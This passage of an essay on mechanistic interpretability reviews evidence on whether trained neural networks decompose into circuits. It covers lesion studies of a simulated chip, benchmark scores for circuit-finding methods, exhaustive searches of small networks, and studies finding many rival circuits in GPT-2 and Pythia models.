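In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system whose parts are well known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, and treated three video games as its behaviours. They then disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. This had no effect on the games for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and affected only one or two for the other 385.

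Some transistors therefore seemed to be specific to *Donkey Kong*. But the chip carries out general instructions, such as adding two numbers, and different games use different mixtures of them. No transistor is dedicated to running *Donkey Kong*, just as Gregory's resistor was not a hum-suppressor. Jonas and Kording also analysed the transistors' activity with several methods that neuroscientists use on brain recordings. They found many patterns, but these did not reveal how the chip processes information.

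The method clearly caused this failure. The ontological reading is false of the chip, because engineers built it from parts with separate tasks, such as registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The intractability reading is also false, since engineers can reconstruct a chip's design by recognising groups of transistors as logic gates, and groups of gates as larger parts.

The study is a good reason not to conclude that a system is integrated just because attempts to decompose it have failed. But it gives little reason to expect a neural network to have parts, because the chip's designers divided it into parts partly to manage its complexity, and training doesn't require this.

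### Networks with a circuit built in

Interpretability researchers can run a similar control by building networks whose circuits they already know. Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are small multi-layer perceptrons. Researchers usually define a circuit in a transformer as a set of edges, the connections between these components, rather than a set of individual units.

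Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. The resulting network is certain to contain the program's steps, but its weights are much tidier than those that training produces. InterpBench, a collection of test networks by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), is more realistic because its networks learn their weights through training. However, that training rewards them for following a chosen circuit and penalises influence from components outside it.

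In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits, two built into models compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. They used statistical tests to check whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour disappears without the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary edges. The two built-in circuits had the ideal properties, while the four from trained transformers had them to varying degrees.

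That result fits the ontological reading, that the trained models have no clean circuits. It fits the other readings equally well, because Shi and colleagues tested only four circuits, and the same models might contain better ones. The second test is also hard to pass in a network with backups, because a behaviour can survive the loss of a good circuit.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common standard for comparing methods. The benchmark includes a network with a known circuit. The network's task, called indirect object identification, is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom passed a spoon to", where the answer is "Anna". Each method scores every edge for importance, and its result is the probability that a randomly chosen edge inside the circuit scores higher than one outside it. Perfect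 recovery gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 0.71 to 0.81 for five methods, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Even the best method ranks the wrong edge higher in about one comparison out of five, although the circuit certainly exists. According to the table of predictions, this looks like a limit of the methods.

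Another possible explanation is that benchmarks of this kind assume a single correct circuit, as Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) object in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. If training also created other routes to the right answer, the benchmark could mark a method down for finding one of them. InterpBench's training penalty is meant to prevent such routes, so this probably explains only part of the shortfall.

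### Scores on ordinary language models

Nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary language model, so the benchmark measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the full model's. For each model and task, a method produces circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges. When a circuit runs, the edges outside it carry signals from a different input, chosen to push the model towards a different answer. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's output favours the right answer as strongly as the full model's does, and 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one. The method's score is the average distance between its circuits' faithfulness and 1 across all sizes, so lower is better.

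The latest results that Arad and colleagues report are from November 2025. They include new methods from three teams, though few of these methods covered every model:

| Task | Model | Random edges | Best earlier method | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
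| Simple multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Hard science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | Not tested |

A method would score 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing even with half of the edges. The best methods do far better than that, and Mueller and colleagues conclude from their comparison of methods that the field has made real progress.

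The scores are a poor measure of small circuits, though, because each range of sizes counts in proportion to its width. Circuits with under 1% of the edges affect only about a hundredth of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges and everything at 2% would still score about 0.014, close to the best in the table. So a method can get a nearly perfect score and still fail completely when circuits are limited to 1% of the edges.

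High scores are also ambiguous. If a behaviour needed about a fifth of the edges, even a perfect method would score roughly 0.15. The score of 0.18 on hard science questions could therefore mean either that the methods failed to find a small circuit or that the model has none.

Matching the model's behaviour also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. One version of it was the worst of the five methods at finding the known circuit, scoring 0.71 where higher is better, but it scored 0.03 on GPT-2, where lower is better. Another version scored 0.78 on the known circuit and 0.29 on GPT-2. This comparison is only suggestive, because it involves a single built-in circuit and the differences are small.

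One of the new methods chooses edges by integer linear programming, a technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. Integer linear programming is NP-hard in general, but solvers often handle it well. According to Arad and colleagues, this method did especially well at matching the models' behaviour, though it also produced the 0.45 in the table. Even an exact solution may not be the smallest faithful circuit, because the solver works from estimates of what each edge contributes.

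### Searching every circuit

An exhaustive search does not depend on such estimates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ran one on multi-layer perceptrons trained to compute simple logical functions. Their main example computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three units each. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

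They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Every unit had to act as a gate, such as AND or OR, whose output could be worked out from the gates feeding into it. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 across the network.

In another XOR network, they list all 24 readings of one circuit with two units in each hidden layer. One unit's value is high when both inputs are 0, middling when one is 1, and low when both are 1. If we count middling values as "on", the unit is a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are 1. If we count them as "off", it is a NOR gate, which is on only when both inputs are 0. The other unit in the same layer is ambiguous in the same way, and how we read these two units affects how we can read the later ones.

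Some of this disagreement comes from treating a unit with three levels as if it had only two. Reporting all three levels would remove the need to choose between NAND and NOR. The differences among the 85 circuits are harder to dismiss, because the circuits contain different units and connections.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and for some networks Méloux and colleagues found no valid explanation. However, they only considered gates located in single units, so they could have missed gates spread over several.

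Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. This may matter for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. Training doesn't seem to be why a network has several explanations, since some networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate also had several.

A network with five units in each hidden layer has 40 connections, which can form about 1.1 trillion different sets. In the larger comparisons, Méloux and colleagues therefore tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so the real number of circuits is higher than their counts.

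They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they narrowed its later layers to three units and searched only those layers. They found 3,209 circuits that did the same work as those layers. Each one, joined to all of the earlier layers, reproduces the full network's behaviour. The combined circuits need not be small, because they may include every unit in the earlier layers.

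The results for the tiny networks count against the ontological reading under a lenient standard that accepts any circuit smaller than the network. They also count against the intractability reading, because the search finished. They show that decomposition can also fail in a different way, when researchers find too many candidates and have no basis for choosing among them.

### Rival circuits in language models

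There is now similar evidence from language models, which matters because small networks that compute XOR might be a special case. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentences about Anna and Tom when all other edges are set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two most different circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, and both always preferred the right name.

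This overlap is small, but it is twice what chance would produce. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges by Chen and colleagues' definition, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

They ran the search 20 times, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, which they treat as evidence that no common mechanism exists. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge, and the 11 edges alone chose the right name over 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested every subset of the 11 and found three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. These three form a chain from the input, through the first MLP block and an attention head near the end, to the output.

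Removing any one of the chain's three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing one edge at a time would therefore have missed their importance, as it would with units that back each other up. When Chen and colleagues divided the task by separating sentences that repeat the first name from those that repeat the second, they found accurate circuits for each kind without any of the three edges.

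The circuit has only three edges, but the MLP block on this path contains 3,072 hidden units. The proofs by Adolfi and colleagues are about choosing individual units, so finding a small circuit of large components does not show that their queries are easy for GPT-2.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect rival circuits. Suppose 30 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the score for the right answer. They have about a billion subsets, but every subset's total lies between 0 and 30. Dividing that range into steps of 0.001 puts about 36,000 subsets in each step on average. When the right answer's score leads by a comfortable margin, small differences in the total do not change the model's output. Assuming that the effects of edges roughly add up, Chen and colleagues prove a more general result, which also shows that some of the matching circuits have little in common.

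The number of rival circuits depends on how strict the test is. When another search method looked for circuits that only had to preserve the right answer on the sentence task, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of all the edges in either one. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Many rivals may match the model on one choice but not on the rest of its predictions.

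Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits that look different can work the same way. They studied five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, on the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They searched for circuits using common words, rare words and several groups in between, and ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

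The circuits for rare and common words contained different edges, but edges found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues could also swap internal signals between groups without disrupting the copying.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Removing components showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. This makes the Pythia result much more convincing, although the tests could still miss differences in the features inside a component.

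The two studies of language models are compatible. Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ from one another, while Bayat Makou and colleagues let the results of an ordinary method vary without forcing them to differ. A model could have one mechanism that usually performs the task and many other sets of edges that could each perform it alone.

### When there are too many candidates

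In these cases, any of the rival circuits will do for a researcher who wants a small faithful one, but finding one is not enough to explain how the network actually produces its behaviour. A sufficient circuit shows what part of the network could do alone, whereas all the rival circuits are present when the full network runs.

A city may have a hundred equally short routes from the station to the museum. A visitor can use any of them, but someone who wants to know which streets people take has to look at the traffic, not just a list of possible routes.

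Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations if each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motions in different terms. Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they make the same predictions about every intervention that matters, but it is less reassuring when an engineer disables one circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour and another circuit can still produce it.

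One could also choose the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit justifies rejecting a completely different explanation, and simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Choosing the smallest would also bring back the NP-hard query. As Adolfi and colleagues point out, a circuit is easier to find when several exist, but that doesn't make it easier to prove that no other circuit is smaller.

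When a researcher says that a network "cannot be decomposed" because it has too many decompositions, the problem is that there is no standard for choosing one set of parts as the network's own. The claim therefore matches none of the three readings, since the parts exist and a feasible method has found them.

### Does the evidence count against helpful structure?

Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence suggests that trained networks lack a structure that makes circuits easy to find. They base this on the results of existing search methods, which often disagree with each other and return circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary units.

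The paper also cites three studies from 2024 as signs that worst-case results reflect real difficulty. One is the study by Shi and colleagues, which tested particular circuits rather than looking for the best ones. Another, by Dan Friedman and colleagues, describes simplified models that match the originals on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar data. That is a good warning about testing, but it does not measure how hard circuits are to find.

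The third, by Lei Yu and colleagues, found that circuits from earlier methods often didn't work when run alone. But Yu and colleagues also introduced a method, DiscoGP, that finds circuits that do. If a different method finds a working circuit in the same network, the earlier failure was due to the method used. Chen and colleagues adapted DiscoGP to find their rival circuits in GPT-2.

The experiments of Hadad and colleagues suggest the same, since a stricter test eliminated the failures on slightly altered images. Disagreement between methods is also weak evidence of hardness, because methods would disagree too if many circuits were equally good. Chen and colleagues found that the tool that removes components one at a time returned different circuits for GPT-2 when they changed only the order in which it considered the attention heads.

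Adolfi and colleagues give redundancy as their example of helpful structure, and the studies of rival circuits have since found a great deal of it. That evidence weakens their case, at least for the task of finding some faithful circuit among a model's heads and blocks. But the newer studies don't show that small or minimal circuits of individual units are easy to find.

Real integration could still explain some of the failures. The clearest successes are on narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names. A model might use most of its components to answer hard science questions. To confirm this, researchers would need a lower bound on circuit size, such as blocking sets provide.

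The running times of existing methods don't help much either, because a fast method may miss the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a method whose running time grows only as roughly the square of the number of places it examines in a network.

In a more direct test, researchers would train many networks of different sizes in the same way and record how long an exact solver takes to find the smallest faithful circuit in each one and prove that none is smaller. If the typical time rose only slowly with size, that would be good evidence that trained networks have structure that makes the search easier. If it doubled with every few units added, and continued to do so with better solvers, the intractability reading would have its first direct support from trained networks. Neither the exhaustive searches of tiny networks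 nor the 2026 studies of language models show how solving time grows with size. Even a steep rise could be measured only up to the largest network the solver could finish, and applying the result to larger networks would require assuming that the trend continues.
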